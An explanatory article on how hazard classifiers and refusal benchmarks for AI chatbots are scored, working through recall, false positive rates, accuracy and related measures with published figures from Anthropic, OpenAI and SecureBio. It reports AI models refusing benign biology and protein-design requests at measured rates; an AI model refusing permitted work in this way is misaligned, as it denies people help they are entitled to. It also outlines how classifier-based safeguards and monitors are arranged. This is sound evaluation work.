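# Evaluating classifiers for hazardous content: recall, accuracy and false positives

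## What does a hazard classifier do, and how is it scored?

A hazard classifier is an automated system that labels a query, an answer or a whole conversation as falling inside or outside a dangerous domain. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots, mostly to find conversations about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and about cyberattacks. They also publish the classifiers' detection rates, overall accuracy and sometimes false-alarm rates. To get these figures, a tester runs the classifier on queries that people have already labelled and counts how often its labels match theirs. Deciding on the correct labels is harder than counting the matches, and so is knowing which of several possible ratios a published percentage represents.

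Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a classifier for nuclear-weapons queries with the US nuclear security agency, and compares it to an email spam filter. The comparison is fair as a description of how the classifier works. A hazard classifier is usually a much smaller AI system than the chatbot it guards, and its developer trains it on examples sorted according to a written policy. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution, and says one of the rules allows help with college chemistry homework but forbids help with making the most tightly controlled chemical-weapons agents. To change the classifier, a developer starts by changing the policy. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company made the biology classifier on its Fable 5 model less prone to false alarms. Staff rewrote the constitution to exempt benign uses, produced new training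 data from it, and retrained the classifier.

A harmful query, then, is one that the written policy tells the classifier to flag. The person who typed it may be entirely harmless.

### Where it sits, and what a flag sets off

A classifier that checks the query can act before the chatbot starts writing, but it has to predict how dangerous the answer would be. One that checks the answer can assess the actual text, though it may have to cut the chatbot off halfway. Anthropic first used separate classifiers for queries and answers, then replaced them with one that scores the whole exchange, because an answer that looks innocuous alone can be plainly harmful when read with its question. This change increased compute use by 50%. Anthropic offset the increase by first screening exchanges with a classifier that needs less compute and passing only the suspicious ones to the full classifier.

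The input can also include more than what the user types. On Fable models, the checks cover stored memory, files, web search results and content from connected apps, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. A document can therefore trigger a block that the user's own words would not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which covers a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code, describes scans of user messages, calls to external tools and the final output. A test made up of single typed questions doesn't cover this other input. Results also depend on whether the test counts exchanges or whole conversations. A classifier that scores each exchange has ten chances to flag a ten-exchange conversation, so catching 80% of harmful exchanges is not the same as catching 80% of harmful conversations.

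The company decides what happens when a classifier flags something. The bluntest response is to block the answer. On Fable models, Anthropic mostly uses fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests, and Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests about offensive hacking. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, without fallback. A company can also send a flagged conversation for further review. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier that anyone can download, gives the example of an application that automatically blocks a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt but sends a less certain prompt about regulated advice to a larger classifier or a human reviewer.

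OpenAI can also act against the account behind a conversation. Its 2026 description of the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra lists extra monitoring, stricter blocking, loss of access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, and suspension or a ban. For the earlier ChatGPT agent, OpenAI said it might also notify the police in extreme cases.

How much a classifier's mistake matters depends on what happens next. If a first classifier raises a false alarm and a second one clears it, the user notices nothing, so the developer can let the first one flag freely. Under fallback, the user gets a weaker answer. Banning a working virologist by mistake is more serious. Some false alarms also cost money. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier stops before any output, which it justifies as a way to disrupt coordinated attacks, and it applies the charge only in categories where it reports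 its lowest false positive rates. Misses also vary in how much they matter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions defences that analyse patterns of misuse after the fact, so a query that the live classifier missed may still be detected later, though by then the user has the answer.

A published rate may reflect other safeguards as well as the classifier, since developers also train the chatbot itself to refuse. According to OpenAI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place and found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. These figures describe the model and its safeguards together, because the refusals included replies in which the model merely failed to give a substantive answer, as well as outright blocks.

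### Topic, policy category and intent

"Detection" can mean recognising a topic (is this about biology?), assigning a policy category (is this restricted assistance?), or judging a user's intent (does this person mean harm?). A classifier may do well at one of these and badly at another, and it is not always clear which one a published rate measures.

OpenAI checks ChatGPT agent's content in two steps and scores each step separately. A fast topical classifier decides whether content relates to biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model places it in a taxonomy of threats. The most serious category is weaponization, meaning help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers meaningful help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, which includes a good deal of vaccine research. Low-risk dual use covers general scientific explanation.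 OpenAI reports that the topical classifier found 96.0% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model found 83.8% of weaponization and high-risk dual-use content.

The topical classifier's successes include harmless requests, such as a student's question about cell division, so its 96.0% is not the share of dangerous requests caught. OpenAI tested this classifier on a sample resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels, but tested the reasoning model on deliberately hard cases that biologists had labelled by hand. Because the tests differed, the two numbers don't show that the reasoning model is the weaker component.

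Intent is the hardest of the three to judge, because much of the evidence for it lies outside the text. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Writing working exploits falls under high-risk dual use. Criminals do it, and so do the professionals whom companies hire to test their defences. Anthropic says the two cases differ in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization, but a query seldom proves either. The same problem arises in biology. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and Anthropic points out that the scientists who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril first isolated toxic components of snake venom, so someone who means harm can describe the work as ordinary research.

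Fable 5's policy deals with this by restricting high-risk dual-use requests regardless of who sends them. When the classifier flags an honest security tester's request for an exploit, the flag is therefore scored as a correct detection. The tester doesn't get an answer to a legitimate question, but this isn't counted in the false positive rate.

A benchmark can try to test whether a classifier recognises intent as well as topic. For *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents and had language models write examples that break each rule. They then paired each unsafe example with a safe one on the same topic but with the opposite intent. These pairs would expose a classifier that had learned only the topic, because it would flag both examples. Real traffic also contains harmless conversations on hazardous topics, and Anthropic's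 nuclear classifier flagged some that turned out to be about news from the Middle East. Still, a benchmark of this kind can test only the intent shown in the wording, because no real user wrote the prompts.

OpenAI now relies less on judging a user's intent. With GPT-5, it began training its models to keep the answer safe instead of making a yes-or-no judgement about the user, arguing that many dual-use questions are harmless at a high level and risky only in detail. OpenAI still considers intent at the account level, where it may act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malice or a pattern of escalation. This evidence builds up over many conversations and can't be found in any single query.

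### Four outcomes and the ratios built from them

The tester calculates the scores the same way for all three targets, after deciding which prompts count as positive. Here, the positives are the prompts that the policy defines as harmful. Suppose the tester assembles 1,000 prompts, 100 harmful and 900 benign, and the classifier flags 80 of the harmful prompts and 18 of the benign ones.

| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Total |
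|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (true positives) | 18 (false positives) | 98 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 882 (true negatives) | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Companies often publish it as the detection rate, statisticians call it the true positive rate, and medical researchers call it sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the classifier flags, here 18 of 900, or 2%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 98%. Each of these measures is calculated from a single column of the table, so doubling the number of benign prompts with more of the same kind should change neither recall nor the false positive rate.

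Precision is calculated from the top row. Of the 98 prompts that the classifier flagged, 80 were harmful, so precision is 81.6%. Recall and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator and, in this example, are within two points of each other. Someone worried about missed weapons queries needs recall, while a reviewer opening a flagged conversation needs precision, which is the chance that the conversation is a real case.

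Overall accuracy is the share of all prompts that the classifier labels correctly. Here it correctly labels 80 harmful and 882 benign prompts out of 1,000, for an accuracy of 96.2%. Prevalence is the share of prompts in the test set that are harmful, 10% here, and does not depend on the classifier.

Benchmarks often also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Here F1 is 80.8%, and its calculation does not use the 882 true negatives. Kang and colleagues report F1 along with recall and the false positive rate, because a model that flags aggressively can have high recall while blocking many harmless requests.

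All of these except prevalence depend on a threshold. Many classifiers give each item a score and flag the items that score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same, while precision usually falls. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall should be reported with the false positive rate from the same threshold and a comparable test. For its biology topic classifier, OpenAI chose a threshold that would give a recall of at least 95%, and accepted a precision of 73.7%. Outside testers often cannot choose the threshold. When Kang and colleagues tested Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, the products returned a decision but no explicit score, so the benchmark could measure them only at the setting provided.

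### The accuracy identity

Recall, specificity and prevalence together fix the overall accuracy. Correct labels come from two places. Among the harmful prompts, the number of correct labels is the recall times the number of harmful prompts, 0.80 × 100 = 80. Among the benign prompts it is the specificity times the number of benign prompts, 0.98 × 900 = 882. Add the two and divide by the size of the whole set. The number of harmful prompts divided by the total is the prevalence, and the number of benign prompts divided by the total is one minus the prevalence, so:

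accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With the numbers above, 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.08 + 0.882 = 0.962.

Accuracy is thus a weighted average of recall and specificity, and whoever assembles the test set chooses the weights. Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*, observe that the prevalence of a disease in a study often reflects budget, convenience and which patients were available. In their example, 350 patients took an exercise test for coronary disease, and 227 of them had the disease. The test had a sensitivity, or recall, of about 60% and a specificity of about 91%, which gave an accuracy of 71%. With the same sensitivity and specificity, accuracy would be 89% if 5% of patients had the disease and 63% if 90% did.

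Rearranging the identity makes the dependence easier to see:

accuracy = specificity + prevalence × (recall − specificity)

When recall is lower than specificity, accuracy falls as the share of harmful prompts in the test set rises. In the 1,000-prompt example, recall is 18 percentage points lower than specificity, so accuracy drops by 1.8 points for each ten-point rise in that share. At the same threshold, the same classifier would have an accuracy of 89% on a test set split evenly between harmful and benign prompts.

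## Why can overall accuracy and recall rank classifiers differently?

Changing the proportion of harmful to benign prompts in a test can change which of two classifiers has the higher overall accuracy, even if the classifiers stay the same. This doesn't affect their ranking on recall, which is calculated only from the harmful prompts. The two measures can rank the classifiers differently when one catches more harmful prompts and the other raises fewer false alarms.

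Much of an accuracy score can come from the mix of harmful and harmless prompts, as two trivial classifiers show. A classifier that flags nothing has a recall of 0% and a specificity of 100%, so its accuracy is one minus the prevalence. A classifier that flags everything has an accuracy equal to the prevalence. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, a tenth of them harmful, flagging nothing would score 90%, against 96.2% for the classifier that caught 80 of the 100 harmful prompts. If only 1% of the prompts were harmful, flagging nothing would score 99% and the other classifier 97.8%, so the one that catches no harmful prompts would rank higher on accuracy.

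### How BioTIER is built

The same thing happens with published results. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark tests whether AI models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus to stay in.

The prompts fall into three sets. The first has 249 prompts on the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, which a model should refuse for all general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, including detailed methods of virus engineering. SecureBio recommends refusing these for the public but answering them for verified researchers. The remaining 144 are benign, and a model should always answer them. Ten of the 24 themes in the benign set are deliberately close to the dangerous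 topics.

For a member of the public, 398 of the 542 prompts count as harmful, a prevalence of 73%. If the user were a verified researcher, the dual-use prompts would count as benign, and the prevalence for the same prompts would drop to 46%.

Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each model. If the provider's filter blocked the request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three language models voted on whether the reply contained what the user had asked for. The researchers counted a partial answer with warnings as an answer, and general background in place of the requested detail as a refusal.

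BioTIER tests a model together with its safeguards, so the score depends on which safeguards are on. SecureBio ran the benchmark on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the content filters off, and said it could not draw a clear conclusion from the results about refusals in deployment. If a refusal counts as a flag, recall and accuracy are calculated the same way for a whole system as for a classifier.

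### Astra and Sol change places

The SecureBio figures cited earlier for GPT-6 Astra are from BioTIER, where the model refused 82.9% of harmful requests and allowed 95.3% of benign ones. OpenAI reports them alongside results for an earlier flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66.2% of harmful requests and allowed 99% of benign ones. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the same results for Sol in round numbers and adds that the best models refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts.

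Astra's recall is 16.7 points higher than Sol's, and its specificity is 3.7 points lower. Putting both differences into the accuracy identity gives:

Astra's accuracy − Sol's accuracy = prevalence × 0.167 − (1 − prevalence) × 0.037 = 0.204 × prevalence − 0.037

Astra and Sol are equally accurate when the prevalence is 0.037 / 0.204, or about 18%. Astra is more accurate when a larger share of requests is harmful, and Sol is more accurate when the share is smaller. On BioTIER's own mix, Astra would score 86.2% and Sol 74.9%. If 1% of requests were harmful, Astra would score 95.2% and Sol 98.7%.

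Out of 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, Astra would miss about 17 harmful requests and refuse 465 benign ones, making 482 errors in total. Sol would miss 34 and refuse 99, making 133 errors. A model that refused nothing would make only 100 errors, all of them misses. Someone who thinks a miss is worse than 22 false refusals would still choose Astra.

The 18% figure is rough because the 3.7-point gap on the 144 benign prompts is only about five prompts. If the gap were two prompts smaller, the crossing point would be 12%, and if it were two prompts larger, 23%. The recall gap is much larger, at about 66 prompts, but scores on the harmful prompts also change over time. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks and found that the scores of three had changed by 12 to 28 points, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol could reflect when each was tested. The 1% case assumes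 that ordinary benign requests are as hard to judge as BioTIER's, many of which were designed to be hard. Both models would probably refuse fewer benign requests in ordinary use.

Recall also depends on whose policy defines a harmful request. In OpenAI's tests of Astra without the additional monitors, the model responded safely to 99.8% of the severe biology prompts and 97.0% of the dual-use ones. Adding monitors should not make a system refuse less, so the lower figure on BioTIER presumably comes from different prompts and a different standard. Some of the 17% counted as misses may be requests that OpenAI's policy allows Astra to answer.

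Some pairs of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested show more extreme reversals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of harmful prompts, 96.4%, and answered the smallest share of benign ones, 76.3%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused only 5.6% of the harmful prompts and answered nearly all the benign ones. If 1% of prompts were harmful, Sonnet 4.6 would have an accuracy of 76.5% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at least 97%.

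Testers can avoid the problem by reporting results for harmful and benign prompts separately. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes two approaches among developers, refusing whenever in doubt and refusing very little. Each does well on one of BioTIER's two rates, so a reader needs both. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an attempt one point if the model correctly refuses or correctly answers. Reflection AI averages these points separately for the harmful and benign prompts, though averaging them over all 542 prompts would give the overall accuracy. Its downloadable model Beam scored 64.6% on the harmful prompts and 97.2% on the benign ones. The pooled score would be 73.3%, just below the 73.4% of a model that refuses everything, and it would not show that Beam answers almost every benign question.

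Comparing scores from different testers is riskier. OpenAI's downloadable GPT-OSS-120B refused 61.3% of the harmful prompts when Reflection AI tested it and 47.1% when Marshall and colleagues did. The two teams' set-ups differed in several ways, including which jury of language models they used. The 14.2-point difference is nearly as large as the recall gap between Astra and Sol.

### Does another summary measure settle it?

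Several other measures combine the four outcomes into one number. Their values for Astra and Sol, calculated from the BioTIER rates, are as follows.

| Measure | Astra, 1% harmful | Sol, 1% harmful | Astra, 73% harmful | Sol, 73% harmful | Astra is ahead when the harmful share is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 98.7% | 86.2% | 74.9% | above 18% |
| Matthews correlation | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 | above about 14.5% |
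| F1 | 25.6% | 49.9% | 89.8% | 79.5% | above 12% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.1% | 82.6% | 89.1% | 82.6% | any |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. It is what accuracy would be on a test set split evenly between harmful and benign prompts, so it stays the same whatever the actual mix. A classifier that flags everything scores 50%, as does one that flags nothing. Some researchers instead report Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. It ranks classifiers in the same order because J equals twice the balanced accuracy, minus one.

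*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends the measure for choosing a "judge", a classifier that labels models' answers so that researchers can compare how often each model breaks a rule. If a model breaks a rule in a share x of its answers, the judge will flag a share equal to recall × x + false positive rate × (1 − x). If two models' real rates differ by ten percentage points, the flagged shares will therefore differ by ten points multiplied by J, which is recall minus the false positive rate. A judge with a higher J preserves more of the real difference.

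In one example, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. The first judge catches 63 violations and wrongly flags 133 acceptable answers. The second catches 47 and wrongly flags 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and a slightly higher F1, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). A judge that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

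Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the one that best ranked the models in 75.2% of these choices, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's recall and false positive rate at random between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were much worse than anything a company would use. With more realistic judges, I expect the order of the measures to be more likely to stay the same than the size of the gaps.

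That case is about measuring rates, and it doesn't fully apply to a classifier that blocks people. Balanced accuracy treats one point of recall as worth one point of false positive rate, however many benign queries that point represents. A classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate and another with 81% recall and a 1% false positive rate both have a balanced accuracy of 90%. On 10,000 queries, 100 of them harmful, the first would catch nine more harmful queries and flag 891 more benign ones.

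*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) used Youden's J to check rankings based on refusal rates. Its 141 protein-design prompts come in sets of three that share a task but target a benign, a borderline and a dual-use protein. Of the 19 models tested, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than that of earlier versions. It was no better at catching dual-use prompts, so the drop came from refusing more benign ones, which would count in its favor in a ranking by refusal rate.

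Their J counts refusing the dual-use prompts as correct, which is debatable. One of these prompts asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein could have medical uses. A high J on this benchmark shows that a model separates the tiers sharply, whether or not it should refuse the top one.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1 doesn't count true negatives, so it can be high even when the false positive rate is also high. In the 1,000-prompt example, F1 was 80.8% and the 18 false alarms came from 900 benign prompts, a rate of 2%. If the test had contained only 100 benign prompts, the same 18 false alarms would have been a rate of 18%, with the same F1.

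F1 can also be high for a classifier that does nothing useful. On BioTIER's mix, refusing every prompt would give an F1 of 84.7%, higher than Sol's 79.5%, because most of the prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct.

When classifiers have nearly equal recall, though, F1 can show a difference in false alarms. In the cybersecurity part of the benchmark by Kang and colleagues, a classifier built on GPT-4o had the highest recall, 90.2%, and MDJudge 2 was a tenth of a point behind. But MDJudge 2 had an F1 of 89.1%, against 83.9% for the GPT-4o classifier, which points to fewer false alarms.

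The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the correct labels and the classifier's labels, with each label coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and around 0 for one that guesses, and unlike F1 it uses all four outcomes. It can be written in terms of Youden's J:

Matthews correlation = J × √[prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (flagged share × (1 − flagged share))]

The flagged share is the proportion of all prompts that the classifier flags. When harmful prompts are rare, a classifier that flags many more prompts than are harmful gets a low correlation. At 1% prevalence, Astra would refuse 5.5% of all prompts and Sol 1.7%, so Sol has the higher correlation despite its lower J.

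Neither F1 nor the Matthews correlation distinguishes misses from false alarms. If a weapons classifier's 5 misses and 50 false alarms became 50 misses and 5 false alarms, with the same numbers of true positives and true negatives, both scores would stay the same even though the classifier would miss ten times as many hazardous items.

### Measures that use the whole range of thresholds

All the measures so far describe a classifier at one threshold. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5. The area doesn't depend on prevalence, but it includes performance at thresholds that no developer would use.

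Suppose one classifier scores 60% of harmful prompts above every benign prompt but cannot distinguish the other 40% from benign ones. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80. A second classifier scores every harmful prompt above 90% of the benign ones but cannot distinguish harmful prompts from the remaining 10%, which are benign lookalikes (harmless prompts that share the vocabulary or subject of harmful ones). Its area is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

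If the developer can accept a false positive rate of at most 1%, the first classifier catches 60.4% of harmful prompts and the second catches only 10%, even though the second looks much better. The second reaches that limit when it flags a tenth of the lookalikes, and at that threshold it flags only a tenth of the harmful prompts too.

The areas also depend on which benign prompts the tester chose. If half of them were lookalikes instead of a tenth, the second classifier's area would fall to 0.75, below the first one's 0.80. Specificity and balanced accuracy have the same weakness, because they depend on the kind of benign prompts used, though not on how many there are.

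A precision-recall curve instead plots precision against recall, showing what fraction of flagged prompts are harmful at each level of recall. This curve depends on prevalence. For a classifier that guesses, the area under it is about equal to the prevalence, so roughly 0.73 on BioTIER's mix and 0.01 if 1% of prompts are harmful. An area of 0.7 would therefore be no better than guessing on BioTIER's mix, but far better than guessing at 1% prevalence. Collot and colleagues point out that small test sets also make the low-recall end of the curve unreliable, because precision there is calculated from only a few flagged prompts.

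Both curves require a score for each prompt. Kang and colleagues did not use the area under the precision-recall curve, partly because some commercial classifiers return only a decision. They also doubted that the probabilities extracted from other classifiers were calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of prompts with a score of 0.8 are harmful. This second objection is weaker because the area depends only on the order of the scores.

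Recall at a fixed false positive rate avoids averaging over irrelevant thresholds. The tester sets each classifier's threshold so that it flags a fixed share of benign prompts, such as 1%, and then compares recall. This is usually the most useful single comparison for a hazard classifier, provided that the developer would accept the chosen rate. It doesn't measure recall at other rates, and the ranking of two classifiers can reverse between 1% and 0.1%. It also needs many benign prompts, because 1% of a set of 144 is between one and two prompts.

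The published results for Astra and Sol don't allow this comparison, because the two systems had different false positive rates, 4.7% and 1%. If Sol refused additional requests at random until its false positive rate reached 4.7%, its recall would rise only to 67.5%, far below Astra's 82.9%. Astra's extra refusals therefore catch more harmful requests than random refusals would. But a stricter version of Sol wouldn't refuse at random either, and it might do as well as Astra. The BioTIER figures aren't enough to determine whether Astra is better at telling harmful requests from benign ones or mainly refuses more readily.

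Recall at any threshold averages over different kinds of harmful prompts. Beam refused 67.3% of BioTIER's dual-use prompts but 62.9% of the catastrophic ones, so its overall recall of 64.6% depends on how many of each the benchmark contains. Marshall and colleagues found that one theme accounted for 42–45% of the harmful prompts that the four most cautious models answered.

### When accuracy is the right measure

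Accuracy is informative when the test set has the same mix of hazardous and harmless queries as real use and both kinds of error do equal harm. The classifier with the highest accuracy then does the least harm, and one minus its accuracy is the share of queries it will get wrong, which none of the other measures gives directly.

Sorting flagged conversations between a biology reviewer and a chemistry reviewer might meet both conditions. A random sample of flagged conversations will have the right mix of the two subjects, and sending a conversation to the wrong reviewer wastes about the same few minutes whichever reviewer gets it. Accuracy also works for tests in which a judge picks the better of two answers because, as Collot and colleagues note, the labels are balanced by design.

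A classifier that screens for weapons queries rarely meets either condition. Testers include a far higher share of harmful prompts than real traffic is likely to contain, because otherwise they would have too few to measure recall. Missing a request for help with a weapon also does more harm than refusing a student's homework question. If the developer knows the real prevalence of harmful prompts, reweighting the results with the accuracy identity can correct for the mix, but the two kinds of error would still count equally.

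## What do the published figures for the nuclear classifier show?

Anthropic's August 2025 news post announcing its nuclear classifier gave one test result, an accuracy of 96%. A longer account that Anthropic published with it gave an accuracy of 96.2%, a recall of 94.8% and zero false positives. All three figures come from the same test on made-up prompts. A reader can use them to calculate what share of the prompts was harmful and roughly how many prompts there were, and therefore how much chance alone could have affected the results.

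### From red teaming to a classifier

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile. In April 2024 it began working with Anthropic to find out whether Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its staff red-teamed the models, which means they played the attacker and tried to get dangerous information out of them. They worked in a secure environment because judging whether an answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous can require classified knowledge. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) described the exercise as a pilot due to run through February, and Anthropic had not yet disclosed any findings.

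After a year of red teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic began building a tool to detect the conversations that worried them. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish possible weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, so the list served much the same purpose as a written policy defining a harmful query.

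The NNSA had to write the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic to see it, so the agency may have left out warning signs that are too secret to share with a company. If it did, tests that use prompts written from the list won't show whether the classifier misses those signs. Anthropic doesn't say whether the NNSA left anything out.

The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could simply give the other real examples for testing. Instead, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number generated at more than 300.

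Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined its approach using the NNSA's comments, and the two repeated the cycle.

The NNSA's involvement makes the labels more credible than Anthropic's own would have been. If a company writes the policy, the prompts and the correct labels itself, it can repeat the same misunderstanding of weapons physics in all three, and its test won't reveal the error. But the reviewers apparently saw the classifier's output when they checked it, which can bias a reviewer towards agreeing. Testers can prevent this by asking the experts to label each prompt before they see any output. The bias probably mattered little here, since Anthropic says its synthetic data consisted of clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

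That also limits what the 94.8% means. It is the recall on clear cases, and the classifier missed about one in 19 of them.

### Reconstructing the test mix

Because the classifier raised no false alarms, every error in the test was a missed harmful prompt. The accuracy identity then reduces to:

1 − accuracy = prevalence × (1 − recall)

Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones. Harmful prompts were therefore 3.8 / 5.2, or about 73%, of the total. Both percentages are rounded, so the true share could be from 71% to 75%. By coincidence, this is almost the same as BioTIER's share of harmful prompts when the user is a member of the public.

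The number of prompts is harder to recover, but the misses must come to a whole number that produces both published percentages. Eleven misses would require a total of 286 to 293 prompts, which is too few to match FedScoop's figure. Twelve misses fit a total of 312 to 319, and thirteen fit 338 to 346. No total between 294 and 311 works at all. The smallest test that fits thus had around 316 prompts, divided roughly like this:

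| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 219 | 0 | 219 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 85 | 97 |
| Total | 231 | 85 | 316 |

These counts are inferred from the percentages, assuming that FedScoop's 300-odd prompts are the ones behind Anthropic's results and that each prompt counted once. If there were thirteen misses, the test would have had about 250 harmful prompts and 92 benign ones, which would barely change the calculations below.

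The mix matters because the accuracy figure travelled furthest. FedScoop reported only the 96%, as did Anthropic's own short post. Even a reader who also knew that there were no false positives could not get from there to the recall without knowing the share of harmful prompts:

| Harmful share of the test | Recall if accuracy is 96.2% and there are no false positives |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24% |
| 10% | 62% |
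| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 73% | 95% |

If only 10% of the test set had been harmful, a classifier could have missed more than a third of the weapons queries and still had the same 96.2% accuracy. Even a reader who knew the actual mix of harmful and benign prompts would have needed the false positive count to interpret that figure. If all twelve errors had been false positives, accuracy would still have been 96.2%, but recall would have been 100% and the classifier would have flagged 14% of the benign prompts.

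Anthropic's mix of harmful and benign prompts did not inflate the classifier's accuracy. With the same recall and no false positives, accuracy would have been 97.4% on an evenly split set and 99.5% on a set that was 10% harmful. Anthropic could have reported a higher figure by adding a few hundred easy benign prompts.

The figures are easy to mix up, even when all of them are available. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* was corrected to say that the 5.2% refers to harmful conversations labelled benign, not benign ones labelled harmful. The uncorrected version implied that the classifier would wrongly flag about one in 19 innocent nuclear questions. Anthropic's wording is also confusing. In the caption to its results chart, Anthropic uses "true positives" to mean all the harmful exchanges, including those the classifier missed, and reports that the classifier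 correctly assessed almost 95% of them.

### How far chance could have moved the results

If Anthropic had generated a different 231 harmful prompts by the same method, the classifier would probably have missed a slightly different number, such as nine or sixteen instead of twelve. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range calculated from the test results. If the test were repeated many times and a range calculated each time, a stated percentage of those ranges, usually 95%, would include the true recall.

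The calculation starts from the standard error, the typical distance between a measured recall and the true one:

standard error = √[recall × (1 − recall) / number of harmful prompts] = √[0.948 × 0.052 / 231] ≈ 0.015

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured value, here from 92% to 98%. This method works poorly when the measured value is close to 100%, because it treats errors in both directions as equally likely. Wilson's interval corrects for this by including every true value that would make the observed result unsurprising. Here it runs from about 91% to 97%.

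The six-point range is important because misses matter most for a weapons classifier. At 97% recall, one harmful query in 33 gets past, compared with one in 11 at 91%. The test is too small to determine which figure is closer to the true recall. If a rival classifier scored 97% on another test of the same size, that wouldn't show it was better, since chance could produce a two-point gap. Anthropic would have needed about 1,900 harmful prompts to reduce the margin of error to one point either way.

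The zero needs a different method. Putting a false positive rate of 0% into the standard error formula gives a standard error of 0, as if 85 prompts had proved that the classifier never raises a false alarm. It makes more sense to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean result became unlikely. If the classifier flags a share f of benign prompts, the chance that it flags none of n prompts is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives a 95% upper limit:

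upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. With 85 benign prompts, the limit is 3 / 85, or about 3.5%.

A classifier that wrongly flagged 2% of benign prompts would still get through 85 of them without a false alarm 18% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 1% would do so 43% of the time. The absence of false alarms on 85 prompts is therefore too little evidence for Anthropic's suggestion that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions". Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 benign prompts without a false alarm, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

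The upper limit on the false positive rate is also higher for any one kind of benign prompt. If the 85 prompts were spread evenly over five subjects, such as reactor engineering, nuclear medicine and arms control, each subject would have 17. Zero false positives on 17 prompts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 16%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one arms-control question in ten would still have about a one-in-six chance of flagging none of the 17.

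An average recall can hide the same sort of problem. The twelve missed prompts might be scattered across every subject, which would suggest a small general weakness. But if they were all about one step in making a weapon, the classifier might miss nearly every prompt about that step. Anthropic's account doesn't break the misses down by subject, so either is possible.

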